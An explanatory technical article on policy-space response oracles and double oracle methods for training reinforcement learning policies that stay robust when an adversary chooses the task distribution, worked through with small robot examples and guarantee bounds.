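# Policy-space response oracles and robustness to adversarially chosen task distributions

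## What does it mean for an adversary to choose the training tasks?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and changes its behaviour to collect more rewards. These programs often perform well under the conditions they practised in and poorly under others. For example, a walking robot that learned on carpet may fall on ice. One remedy is to treat training as a game between two players. A learner trains the program, and an adversary looks for the tasks on which it does worst and makes it face them. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is an algorithm for solving such games when there are too many possible programs and tasks to list. It builds up a pool of programs and a pool of tasks over successive rounds.

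The "adversary" is a way to find out how badly things could go, even if nobody is attacking the robot. In practice, it may just be a search over simulator settings.

### Policies, returns and hidden parameters

A policy is the rule that picks the program's actions. In the general definition of Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a policy takes in everything observed so far and gives a probability for each available action. Simpler policies have no memory and respond only to the current state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward that a policy collects in it is the return. Chance usually plays a part, both in the environment and in the policy, so the quantity to compare is the expected return:

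$$U(\pi,\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The symbol $\theta$ stands for whatever the designer does not know about the environment in advance, such as the friction of a robot arm or the layout of a room, two examples from *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022). The program does not observe $\theta$ directly, though it may be able to work it out by acting and watching what happens.

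Each value of $\theta$ defines a task, which is a complete environment with its own dynamics, rewards and starting states. The set $\Theta$ of allowed values defines a family of tasks. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) studies families whose dynamics vary with such a parameter, and assumes that the parameter stays fixed throughout a task. This assumption makes inference much simpler, because a robot that has worked out how slippery the floor is does not have to do so again during that task.

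For a concrete robot, take the Ant, a four-legged machine in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, gave it a family of 20 tasks, each of which was to reach a different point on a circle around the start. A cut-down version with two goals is enough to show what is at stake. Suppose that only one of the two goals counts in any episode, and that the robot cannot see which. It earns one point for every second that it spends at the goal that counts. The near goal leaves it six seconds there before time runs out, the far goal only three, and there is no time to try both. The returns are then:

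| | Near goal counts | Far goal counts |
|---|---|---|
| Robot walks to the near goal | 6 | 0 |
| Robot walks to the far goal | 0 | 3 |

### Average return and worst-case return

The standard way to train on a family of tasks is domain randomization. The designer settles on a probability distribution over the parameters, usually a uniform one over some range, and the simulator keeps drawing new tasks from it. *GOTT* (2026), a system for teaching robot hands to manipulate objects, resamples all its physics parameters at every reset: an object's friction can come out anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and its mass anywhere from half to three times the nominal value. If $p(\theta)$ is the probability of task $\theta$, the objective is the average return:

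$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{\theta\in\Theta} p(\theta)\,U(\pi,\theta)$$

Randomizing physical parameters during training often helps a good deal. *GzDRL* (2026) compared two policies for a flying robot that balances a pendulum, one trained with fixed physical parameters and one trained while mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to ten per cent. Over 1,000 episodes with randomized parameters, the policy trained with fixed parameters averaged a return of 440 and the other averaged 643, with a wide spread in both cases. These averages over random draws don't show how either policy would perform under the least favourable combination of mass, inertia and motor response.

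Widening the range also has a drawback. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a policy optimized across very different dynamics may behave cautiously even on the ordinary robot, and randomization gives no guarantee for conditions far from those in training.

The two-goal example shows the weakness of an average. If each goal counts half the time, walking to the near goal earns 3 on average and walking to the far goal earns 1.5. Domain randomization therefore produces a robot that always walks to the near goal, which earns nothing whenever the far goal counts. Lanier and colleagues point out that average performance may be adequate where the training mix resembles deployment conditions, but unacceptable where safety is at stake and the dangerous conditions carry little weight in the average.

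The alternative is to maximize the worst-case return:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ U(\pi,\theta)$$

This means finding the task on which each policy does worst, then choosing the policy whose worst result is best. With infinitely many tasks, there might be no single worst one, only a sequence of ever worse ones. Grand-Clément proves that a worst case exists when states and actions are finite and the set of possible dynamics is compact (here, closed and bounded). In the example, the robot's best policy is to choose at random, walking to the near goal with probability $\tfrac13$ and to the far goal otherwise. It then expects $6 \times \tfrac13 = 2$ points if the near goal counts and $3 \times \tfrac23 = 2$ points if the far goal does. Its worst case has risen from 0 to 2, while its average has fallen from 3 to 2.

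Yang and colleagues connect the two objectives by letting an adversary move the task distribution up to a set distance from the one used in training. A limit of zero gives the average objective, and no limit gives the worst-case objective. How to set the limit, and how to keep the adversary from choosing tasks that nobody could solve, is a separate problem.

### The game between learner and adversary

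A maximum over policies of a minimum over tasks is a two-player zero-sum game in which the learner receives $U(\pi,\theta)$ and the adversary receives $-U(\pi,\theta)$. Each player may also randomize by using a mixture, which is a set of policies or tasks with a probability for each. The player draws one at the start of an episode and keeps it to the end. Let $\sigma$ be the learner's mixture, $q$ the adversary's, and $U(\sigma,q)$ the return averaged over both draws.

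It may seem odd that an adversary should ever want a mixture. If the policy is already fixed, it has no use for one. Whatever probabilities it puts on the tasks, the result is a weighted average of the returns, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term:

$$\sum_{\theta} q(\theta)\,U(\pi,\theta)\ \ge\ \min_{\theta}\,U(\pi,\theta)$$

Against a fixed policy, an adversary that can choose any task distribution does just as well by putting all the probability on the policy's worst task. If a robot always walks to the near goal, the adversary always chooses the task that rewards reaching the far goal. The same holds against a fixed mixture of policies.

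Once the learner can respond, the adversary needs a distribution over tasks, because the learner can specialize in any single task. If the adversary always makes the far goal count, the robot soon learns to walk there and earns 3. Always choosing the near goal is worse for the adversary, because the robot learns to earn 6. But if the near goal counts one time in three and the far goal two times in three, walking to either earns 2 on average, and further training can't improve on that.

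These two mixtures form an equilibrium, a pair from which neither player can gain by changing its own part. The reason the number 2 came up on both sides is the minimax theorem:

$$\max_{\sigma}\min_{q}\,U(\sigma,q)\;=\;\min_{q}\max_{\sigma}\,U(\sigma,q)$$

The left side is the most the learner can guarantee if it commits first, and the right side is the lowest the adversary can hold the learner to if the adversary commits first. Without mixtures, the two values can be far apart. In the example, a learner that must choose a single row of the table can guarantee only 0, while an adversary that must choose a single column cannot hold the learner below 3.

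Every policy in the example earns 2 against the adversary's equilibrium mixture, including the one that always walks to the near goal and has a worst case of 0. Training a single policy on the hardest distribution of tasks is therefore not enough to make that policy robust. The learner's equilibrium mixture, however, is guaranteed to earn at least 2 on average whichever task the adversary chooses.

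With finitely many policies and tasks, the theorem holds as long as both players may use mixtures. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) sets up such a game between policies and sampled environments, with the probability of meeting a specification as the payoff, and notes that an equilibrium always exists and that all equilibria have the same value. For infinite sets, *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) relies on Sion's more general version of the theorem. This version requires both players' sets of choices to be convex, meaning that any blend of two choices is also an available choice, and one of the sets to be compact. The payoff must also satisfy conditions on its continuity and shape.

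Neural networks cause problems for convexity. Averaging the weights of a network that walks a robot to the near goal and one that walks it to the far goal does not produce a network that does each half the time, and the resulting robot may well fall over. Mixtures, which are probability distributions over networks, solve this problem because a weighted average of two mixtures is also a mixture.

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, show that when tasks differ only in their rewards, a single policy can do as well as any mixture of policies, provided it can choose its actions at random. The return then depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each state, and one randomizing policy can reproduce the frequencies of a mixture. The two-goal robot, for example, needs only one policy that tosses a weighted coin at the start. When friction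 or wind varies, the same policy visits different states in different tasks, so this argument no longer applies.

The theorem does not give a practical way to find the equilibrium. Rickard and colleagues observe that the full table needs a row for every deterministic policy, and that the number of such policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Four actions and 100 states already make about $10^{60}$ rows, so PSRO is designed to avoid writing out the full table.

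### Fixing the task or disturbing every step

Much of the work on adversaries in reinforcement learning concerns a different kind of opponent, one that interferes throughout the episode. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known example. It adds a second neural network that observes the state at every timestep and applies forces to the robot, for instance to both feet of a two-legged walker. Training alternates between the two networks, improving one while holding the other fixed. Lanier and colleagues list other work in which the adversary tampers with the robot's actions or corrupts its observations.

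Pinto and colleagues had their adversary apply forces because they considered it infeasible to list every way a simulator might differ from the world, and argued that many of these differences act like extra forces. Higher friction, for instance, resembles a push against the direction of motion. Their experiments gave the idea some support. Policies trained against the adversary, with standard mass and friction, coped better with changed mass and friction than policies trained without it.

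A fixed task and a moving disturbance nonetheless call for different behaviour, because the robot can learn about a fixed task during the episode. Grand-Clément gives a small example in which a policy repeatedly returns to a fork where one action leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the task determines which is which. A policy without memory can do no better than choose at random each time, which gives a worst-case return of about 2.37 with a discount factor of 0.9. A policy with memory guesses once, sees the result, and chooses correctly from then on, which raises the return to about 4.29. A policy that knew the task from the start would get 4.74. If the adversary can instead choose again at every visit which action is rewarded, past results no longer help the policy predict the next one, and the best worst-case return drops back to 2.37.

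*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) recounts that Iyengar distinguished in 2005 between a static model, in which the adversary must make the same choice each time a given state and action recur, and a dynamic model, in which its choice may change. The dynamic adversary has more freedom, so the learner can never guarantee a higher return against it than against the static one. Iyengar used the dynamic model because computing the best policy for the static one is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known.

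Guarding against constant change when the task is fixed is safe, but it can make a policy needlessly cautious. Rickard and colleagues describe a related problem for a drone flying near obstacles. The wind is unlikely to push it both left into one obstacle and right into another, but a method that assumes the worst case separately for each movement has to prepare for both. Some environments do change during an episode, however, or appear to because of hidden variables. Wang and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application. An adversary that stays constant over time is suitable if the designer believes the real environment works like the simulator but with different, unknown probabilities, while one that reacts to the past is suitable if the designer believes the simulator leaves out something important.

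From here on, "adversary" means a player that fixes the task before the episode begins and has no further move. The task can still include disturbances during the episode, such as wind. In one experiment by Lanier and colleagues, horizontal forces push a simulated running robot at every timestep. Before the episode, the adversary chooses only the two numbers that define the probability distribution of those forces. The simulator then draws each force from that distribution, so the adversary cannot time a push to catch the robot off balance.

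## How does PSRO train a policy against such an adversary?

PSRO begins with a few policies and tasks and finds the equilibrium of the small game between them. It then searches for a better policy and a harder task, adds both, and solves the slightly larger game. The method extends double oracle, a 2003 algorithm designed for a robot that plans a route while an opponent sets the penalty for each possible route.

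### Double oracle

In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) imagined a robot that has to cross a building unseen. The robot has a map but cannot detect the sensors that an adversary has hidden there. Each sensor placement assigns a cost to each location, with higher costs for locations in view. The adversary picks a placement before the robot sets off and cannot change it afterwards. Each placement is therefore a task, and the tasks differ only in their rewards.

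This is a zero-sum game with a row for every policy and a column for every placement. The full table may be huge, but finding a best response is easy once the other player's mixture is fixed. Given probabilities for the placements, a standard route planner can average the losses and find the path with the lowest total. Given probabilities for the paths, the adversary can check each placement and keep the one with the highest average loss for the robot. A procedure that finds a best response to a fixed mixture is called an oracle, and double oracle uses one for each player.

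The algorithm starts with one arbitrary path and one arbitrary placement. In each round it solves the restricted game, in which the players may use only the paths and placements found so far. Each oracle then finds a best response to the other player's mixture, and the algorithm adds these responses to the pools. It stops when neither response is new.

If each oracle's best response is already in its player's pool, the restricted equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game, because each oracle searches all of its player's options, including those outside the pool. With finitely many rows and columns, the algorithm must eventually reach this point, though in the worst case only after adding all of them.

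McMahan and colleagues expected most options never to enter the pools, since a robot wouldn't benefit from a path that takes it far out of its way. In one of their tests, on a grid of 54 by 45 cells with 328 possible placements, the algorithm stopped after 47 rounds with fewer than 50 placements in its pool.

McMahan and colleagues also tested a single-oracle version, which includes every placement from the start and adds only paths. It works well if the adversary has few options. But two sensors and 100 possible locations allow 4,950 placements, and they judged that storing a full list of costs for so many would take too much memory.

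### From route planning to PSRO

Double oracle relies on exact best responses and exact payoffs. A route planner with a complete map can compute both. For a walking robot controlled by a neural network, nobody can compute the best policy exactly, and there is no formula for a policy's expected return.

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) adapted the algorithm to such cases and called the result policy-space response oracles. The pools in their version contain whole policies, usually neural networks. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the exact oracle by training a new network against the opponent's mixture, which gives an approximate best response. Each entry in the payoff matrix is an average over many simulated episodes rather than an exact payoff.

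Lanctot and colleagues also let PSRO use any meta-solver, a procedure that turns the payoff matrix into a mixture for each player, whereas double oracle always uses the equilibrium of the restricted game. Several older algorithms are special cases. PSRO becomes iterated best response if the meta-solver puts all the probability on the opponent's newest strategy, fictitious play if it gives equal probability to all the opponent's past strategies, and double oracle if it uses the equilibrium probabilities.

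In the games that Lanctot and colleagues studied, such as laser tag and poker, every player trains a policy. Using PSRO for robustness requires one player to pick tasks instead.

### The algorithm step by step

With a learner and a task-picking adversary, the procedure is as follows:

1. Put at least one policy in the learner's pool and at least one task in the adversary's.
2. Run every policy on every task and record the average returns in the payoff matrix.
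3. Use the meta-solver to compute the learner's mixture $\sigma$ and the adversary's mixture $q$.
4. Train a new policy on tasks drawn from $q$.
5. Search for a task on which $\sigma$ earns as little as possible.
6. Work out how much the new policy and the new task would gain for their players. Stop if the total is small enough or the computing budget has run out.
7. Otherwise add the new policy and task to the pools, run the missing pairs, and return to step 3.

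In pseudocode:

```
policies = [initial policy]
tasks    = [initial task]
payoff   = average return of each policy on each task

repeat:
    sigma, q   = meta_solver(payoff)
    new_policy = learner_oracle(q)          # high return on tasks from q
    new_task   = adversary_oracle(sigma)    # low return for sigma

    gap = U(new_policy, q) - U(sigma, new_task)
    if gap <= tolerance or budget is spent:
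        return sigma

    add new_policy to policies, unless already there
    add new_task to tasks, unless already there
    fill in the missing entries of payoff
```

The output is a mixture of policies, from which the robot draws one for each episode.

### A robot in the wind

A small example shows how the pools grow. Suppose a robot has to stay on its feet, and the tasks are wind from the left, calm, and wind from the right. It can stand upright, brace against wind from the left, or brace against wind from the right. The returns are:

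| | Left wind | Calm | Right wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Brace left | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Brace right | 0 | 4 | 8 |

PSRO starts with only one policy, upright, and one task, calm, so it does not yet have this table. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume both oracles are exact.

At the first stage the restricted game has a single entry, 10. Upright is already the best policy for calm weather, so the learner has nothing to add. But upright earns only 2 in wind from either side, so the adversary could add either wind, and it adds left wind.

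At the second stage the adversary can choose between calm and left wind, and it always chooses left wind. The learner's best response is to brace left, which earns 8. Staying upright would also earn only 2 in right wind, but that is no better for the adversary than the left wind it already has, so the adversary has no reason to add it.

The learner now has two policies, and at the third stage it mixes them. If it stands upright with probability $p$ and braces left otherwise, it expects

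$$10p+4(1-p)\ \text{ in calm},\qquad 2p+8(1-p)\ \text{ in left wind}.$$

These are equal when $p=\tfrac13$, and both are then 6, which is the value of the restricted game. In right wind, the same mixture earns only $\tfrac13\times 2+\tfrac23\times 0$, or about 0.67. Right wind is not yet in the pool, so the restricted game leaves this out. The adversary's oracle searches all the tasks, finds right wind and adds it to the pool.

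At the fourth stage bracing left has become a liability. It earns nothing in right wind, so giving it any probability would pull the learner's worst case below 2. The learner goes back to standing upright every time. One equilibrium mixture for the adversary is to choose right wind every time, and the learner's best response to that is to brace right, for a return of 8. (The adversary could also choose left wind up to a quarter of the time, and the learner's best response would be the same.)

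The pools now contain every strategy in the game. An even mix of the two braces earns 4 in every kind of weather, so the learner no longer plays upright. If the adversary chooses each wind half the time, both braces earn 4 and upright earns 2, so the learner cannot earn more than 4. Neither oracle finds an improvement, and the algorithm stops.

| Stage | Learner's mixture | Adversary's mixture | Value of restricted game | True worst-case return | Added next |
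|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upright | Calm | 10 | 2 | Left wind |
| 2 | Upright | Left wind | 2 | 2 | Brace left |
| 3 | ⅓ upright, ⅔ brace left | ½ calm, ½ left wind | 6 | 0.67 | Right wind |
| 4 | Upright | Right wind | 2 | 2 | Brace right |
| 5 | ½ brace left, ½ brace right | ½ left wind, ½ right wind | 4 | 4 | Nothing |

Domain randomization with equal probabilities would have selected upright, which has the highest average return, 4.67, but a worst-case return of 2. The final PSRO mixture has an average return of 4, and its expected return is never below 4.

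The true worst-case return did not rise steadily. Stopping at the third stage would have left a robot less robust than the initial one, even though its worst return in the payoff matrix was 6. The drop was partly due to luck. Left and right wind tied at the second stage, and if the adversary had added right wind, the worst case would have risen directly from 2 to 4.

### Pools, payoffs and mixtures

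In a game between two trained players, both pools contain neural networks. An adversary that picks tasks needs no network, because it only has to set up the simulator, so its pool can be much simpler. In the random-push experiment by Lanier and colleagues, the adversary's pool holds pairs of numbers. Other pools could hold room layouts or short programs.

The initial pools can be small or large. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021) used PSRO to plan patrols against poachers in a national park, where the unknown parameters describe how the poachers behave. They started with one random setting of those parameters and several simple patrol policies, and suggested that the initial pool could also include rangers' own strategies. Yang and colleagues had only 20 tasks and put all of them in the matrix from the start, with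 equal probabilities. Their adversary therefore needs no oracle, only new probabilities each round, much as in the single-oracle algorithm of 2003.

Each round adds one row and one column to the payoff matrix. With $m$ policies and $n$ tasks already in the pools, that means $m+n+1$ new entries, and the old ones stay as they are. The number of episodes needed per entry depends on how random the outcomes are. Lanier and colleagues ran 100 episodes per entry for their simulated robots, but only one in a grid world where both the environment and the policies were deterministic. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) applies double oracle to a game in which one player picks a "visibility profile" and the other an attacking policy. It says that storing the payoffs is not strictly necessary but avoids repeating simulations.

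The meta-solver works only with this matrix and never runs the simulator. If $M_{ij}$ is the return of policy $i$ on task $j$, the learner's equilibrium mixture solves

$$\max_{\sigma,\,v}\ v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \sigma_i M_{ij}\ \ge\ v\ \text{ for every task } j,$$

where the probabilities $\sigma_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly for small matrices. Lanier and colleagues used 2,000 steps of fictitious play instead. In each step, both players pick their best option against the other's average choice so far. This usually took a second or less.

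Lanctot and colleagues warn that policies trained against exact equilibrium mixtures may do badly in situations that those mixtures never produce. At the fourth stage of the wind example, the learner trains only in right wind. Bracing right has a return of 4 in calm weather in the table, but a neural network that had never trained in calm weather might fall over. Lanctot and colleagues therefore tried meta-solvers that give every strategy in the pool some minimum probability. Yang and colleagues adapted one of these to also keep each task's probability below an upper limit. Researchers have since proposed many other meta-solvers, and Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used separate ones for training and for the final mixture.

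### Training the learner

The learner's oracle looks for the policy with the highest average return under the adversary's current mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}\approx\arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{\theta} q(\theta)\,U(\pi,\theta)$$

This is the objective of domain randomization, with the adversary's probabilities in place of the designer's, so existing training code needs little change. At each reset, the simulator draws a task from $q$ instead of from a uniform range, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy. Lanier and colleagues chose PSRO partly because they could add it on top of existing reinforcement learning software.

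The policy does not see which task the simulator has drawn. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) describes the same situation in games between trained players, where the opponent draws a policy and does not reveal it. Memory helps here, as it does with any fixed task, and Lanier and colleagues gave their robots' networks a memory for past observations. In the wind example, a policy with memory might stand upright briefly, detect which way the wind pushes, and then brace, and this policy would count as one more row in the table.

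Other kinds of oracle are possible. Yang and colleagues used model-agnostic meta-learning, which looks for network weights that give good results on any one task after a few more training steps. They also compared training each new network from scratch with continuing from the previous one. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses Python programs as policies instead of neural networks. A language model writes several variants of the current policy, and the algorithm keeps the one that scores highest in simulation.

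Training on a mixture takes more effort than training on the adversary's latest task, but it addresses a problem that the wind example shows. A learner that always responds to the latest task can cycle forever. It braces left against left wind, and the adversary switches to right wind. It then braces right, and the adversary switches back. Every policy after the first has a worst-case return of 0.

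Lanier and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a small grid world with a hidden goal. When the learner and adversary trained continuously against each other, without pools, the policies cycled and were nearly deterministic for most of training, although the game's equilibrium requires mixing.

Keeping the old policies breaks the cycle because the meta-solver can go back to them. Sygkounas and colleagues compared their equilibrium mixture with a version that kept only the latest policy, in simulated mazes, obstacle courses and city driving. The latest policy did worse on environments from earlier rounds, while the mixture held its performance across all of them. They report one representative run, with a second in an appendix, because each run produces different environments and averaging across runs would mix unlike tests.

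In their system, however, each new policy still responds only to the latest environment, and the mixing happens afterwards. This keeps old solutions but can miss compromises. Suppose the robot in the wind could also crouch, for a return of 5 in any weather. Crouching is never the best response to a single task, since bracing in the correct direction earns 8 in wind and standing upright earns 10 in calm, so a learner that trains on one task at a time would never find it. Against an even mix of left and right wind, crouching earns 5 on average, bracing in either direction earns 4, and standing upright earns 2. A learner that trains on the mixture would discover the crouch, and its guaranteed return would rise from 4 to 5.

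Evidence from games between trained players also suggests that a single opponent is too narrow a training partner. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of policies together in laser tag, repeated the training with different random seeds, and then swapped partners between runs. When policies were paired with partners from other runs, average reward fell by 34 per cent on the smallest map and 72 per cent on the largest. With a parallel version of PSRO, in which policies train against mixtures of policies, the losses were 5.5 and 15 per cent. These figures do not carry over directly to tasks, because a task condition such as wind does not learn as an opponent does, but a policy can overfit to a narrow set of conditions in much the same way.

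### Finding harder tasks

The adversary's oracle looks for the task on which the learner's mixture does worst:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}\approx\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{\pi}\sigma(\pi)\,U(\pi,\theta)$$

This step requires no policy training, because the oracle can measure how hard a task is for the current mixture by running the existing policies on it. If the list of tasks is short, the oracle can try them all, as McMahan and colleagues did with sensor placements.

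Enumerating the tasks quickly becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows. The smallest park in the patrol experiments has 25 squares, each with an unknown attractiveness to poachers. With only ten possible values per square, there would be $10^{25}$ tasks.

Random search is the simplest alternative. Lanier and colleagues add three random new tasks in each round without checking whether they are hard. The meta-solver can give zero probability to any that turn out to be easy. Random search is easy to run in parallel, but it doesn't target the learner's weaknesses. Lanier and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method and suggest that optimizing the adversary directly could make the method useful for tasks with many parameters.

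Xu and colleagues instead trained their adversary to maximize regret, the gap between the best possible return on a task and the learner's return. Calculating regret requires a good policy for every task considered, so the adversary's oracle trains a rival policy while adjusting the task's parameters. Fully retraining the rival after each small change to the task would take too long, so the oracle alternates between updating only the rival, only the parameters, and both together. The new parameters then go into the adversary's pool, and the rival policy goes into the learner's. *Restless and Uncertain* (2021) adapts this design to problems in which a planner divides a limited budget among many changing processes, and also uses reinforcement learning for both oracles.

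A language model can search through environments that are hard to describe with a fixed list of numbers. In the system of Sygkounas and colleagues, the model writes several variations of the current environment as code. The algorithm runs the learner's mixture in each variation and keeps the one where it succeeds least often. Over successive rounds, mazes that began empty gained walls, locked doors and keys. The search may miss a serious weakness if none of the model's candidates exposes it.

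The learner's oracle is also imperfect. Xu and colleagues noticed that a policy trained for one setting of the parameters sometimes lost, on that very setting, to a policy trained for another. They responded by making small random changes to each new task, training extra policies for the altered versions, and adding them all to the pools. They argue that evaluating a policy is much more reliable than training one, so the meta-solver can pick out the good policies and the bad ones do little harm. They add that extra strategies never take the algorithm further from a solution. That is true of the equilibrium it is approaching, but the learner's worst-case performance can still fall temporarily, as it did in the wind example when bracing left joined the pool.

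### Deciding when to stop

Each pair of best responses shows how far the current mixtures are from equilibrium. Let $v$ be the value of the full game, the most that the learner can guarantee. The learner can certainly guarantee what its current mixture earns on the worst task. It cannot guarantee more than its best response earns against the adversary's current mixture, because the adversary could simply keep using that mixture. Therefore

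$$\min_{\theta}U(\sigma,\theta)\ \le\ v\ \le\ \max_{\pi}U(\pi,q).$$

McMahan and colleagues used bounds of this kind and stopped when the gap between them fell below a chosen tolerance. The gap equals the learner's possible gain from switching policy plus the adversary's possible gain from switching task, since the current return $U(\sigma,q)$ cancels when the two are added. This total, called the exploitability of the pair of mixtures, is zero at equilibrium. In the wind example, it is $6-0.67=5.33$ at the third stage and $4-4=0$ at the fifth.

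The best bounds from different rounds can also be combined. After three stages in the wind example, the learner has found a mixture that guarantees at least 2, and the adversary has found one that holds any policy to at most 6. The value of the game must therefore lie between 2 and 6, and it is in fact 4.

These bounds are only as reliable as the oracles. Bighashdel and colleagues note that exploitability can be computed exactly only in small discrete games, and that elsewhere researchers have to estimate it with trained best responses. If training falls short of the best policy, or the search misses the worst task, the estimated gap is too small. Suppose the adversary's oracle had missed right wind at the third stage of the wind example. The worst return it found would have been 6. The learner's best response also earns 6, so the estimated gap would have been zero, and the algorithm would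 have stopped with a robot whose true worst-case return was 0.67.

In practice, a limit on the number of rounds often ends training first. Xu and colleagues set a tolerance for stopping based on both players' improvements, but also limited training to ten rounds to save time. *Restless and Uncertain* also uses both a tolerance and a maximum number of rounds. If training reaches the limit first, the user has a mixture and an estimated gap. It is sensible to check both with a new search for bad tasks, separate from the one used in training.

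## What does the finished policy guarantee?

When PSRO stops, it returns a mixture of policies $\sigma$ and the value $\hat v$ of the last restricted game. This value is the mixture's worst return on the tasks in the pool. The mixture's worst return over all allowed tasks may be much lower, and how much lower it can be depends on how well the adversary's oracle searches.

### A bound on the worst case

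Suppose that the adversary's oracle, in its last search, finds no task that pushes the mixture's return more than $d_a$ below $\hat v$. If $\theta_{\text{new}}$ is the worst task it finds, then

$$U(\sigma,\theta_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ \hat v-d_a.$$

There may be a worse task that the oracle missed. Let $e_a$ be the most by which the true worst task can undercut the one it found:

$$\min_{\theta}U(\sigma,\theta)\ \ge\ U(\sigma,\theta_{\text{new}})-e_a.$$

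Together, these give the guarantee:

$$\min_{\theta}U(\sigma,\theta)\ \ge\ \hat v-d_a-e_a.$$

The learner's side shows how much better another mixture could be. Suppose that the learner's oracle finds no policy that earns more than $d_p$ above $\hat v$ against the adversary's mixture $q$, and that it misses the true best response by at most $e_p$. Then no policy can earn more than $\hat v+d_p+e_p$ against $q$. As in the stopping rule, this also limits the value of the full game, $v$. Subtracting the guarantee from this upper limit gives

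$$v-\min_{\theta}U(\sigma,\theta)\ \le\ d_a+e_a+d_p+e_p.$$

The user can estimate $d_a$ and $d_p$ by running the new policy and the new task in the simulator. The sum of $d_a$ and $d_p$ is the gap in PSRO's stopping rule. Measuring $e_a$ and $e_p$ would require knowing the true worst task and the true best response.

Published proofs make assumptions about these two errors. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) assumes exact oracles, which make both errors zero. It proves that neither player can then gain more than the measured gap by changing its mixture, even with infinitely many strategies, as long as payoffs are continuous and both strategy sets are compact. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) allows each response in a finite game to fall short of the best one by up to $\epsilon$. When the algorithm stops finding new strategies,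 neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$, so the learner's worst-case return is at most $2\epsilon$ below the best achievable.

Deep reinforcement learning provides no such $\epsilon$, so *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* describes its result only as an "empirical equilibrium". *GANGs* (2017), which studies pairs of neural networks trained against each other, defines a weaker concept, the resource-bounded equilibrium, in which neither player can improve using the responses it can find with its limited computing power. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018) uses this concept to describe where training ends. The concept fits PSRO with trained oracles well, but it gives no protection against a task that the search could not reach.

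Sampling adds a smaller error because both $\hat v$ and $d_a$ come from simulated episodes. If the measured return on $\theta_{\text{new}}$ could be too high by $\eta$, the guarantee drops by another $\eta$.

### Why a weak search is dangerous

At the third stage of the wind example, an oracle that missed right wind would have ended training too early. In terms of the bound, the robot is the same in both rows of this table, and only the search differs:

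| Adversary's search | $\hat v$ | Measured drop $d_a$ | Missed drop $e_a$ | True worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds right wind | 6 | 5.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Misses right wind | 6 | 0 | 5.33 | 0.67 |

The weaker search makes the robot look perfectly robust, because the entire drop has moved into the term that nobody can measure.

A weak oracle for the learner does less harm than a weak one for the adversary. In the version of the example where the robot can also crouch, suppose training never discovers crouching. PSRO then ends with the even mix of braces, which guarantees 4 instead of 5. The robot is worse than necessary, with $e_p=1$, but the guarantee of 4 still holds. If safety is the aim, extra computing power may therefore help more in the adversary's search than in training the policies.

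The capture-the-flag study has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its attackers have only three routing rules, so their oracle can check all of them. The estimates of the defenders' expected losses against those rules are therefore reliable, apart from sampling error. The defenders' oracle uses deep reinforcement learning to decide which parts of the map each defender sees. In some trials it found no improvement. No defence can beat a result of zero captures, but in other cases it was not always clear whether a better choice existed.

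### When a mixture beats every single policy

In the original wind example, the even mix of braces guarantees 4, while the best single policy, standing upright, guarantees only 2. The mixture does better because the two braces have different worst tasks and the adversary can choose only one.

Mixing policies gains nothing if the same task is worst for every policy, because the learner can use the policy that does best on that task. When the worst tasks differ, the gain can be large. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) studies how much a new policy is guaranteed to improve on an existing one when the environment's probabilities are uncertain. In one of its examples, no deterministic policy guarantees any improvement, while choosing between two actions with equal probability guarantees an improvement of ½. It also proves that the loss from ruling out randomization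 has no upper limit.

Some designers will rule out a randomized policy. In medicine, for example, Grand-Clément notes that it may be hard to explain to practitioners why a random number generator should make part of a treatment decision. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) finds that requiring a deterministic policy makes the computation harder. Finding the best one is NP-hard even in two-stage problems where only one reward can differ from its expected value.

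### Averages and single episodes

The guarantee applies to the return averaged over both the random choice of policy and chance events during the episode. If we treat the returns in the table as certain, the final mixture's return of 4 in left wind is an average of 8 half the time and 0 the other half. Standing upright earns 2 every time, so it is the safer choice for a single episode in which a return of 0 means a broken robot, even though its worst-case expected return is half the mixture's.

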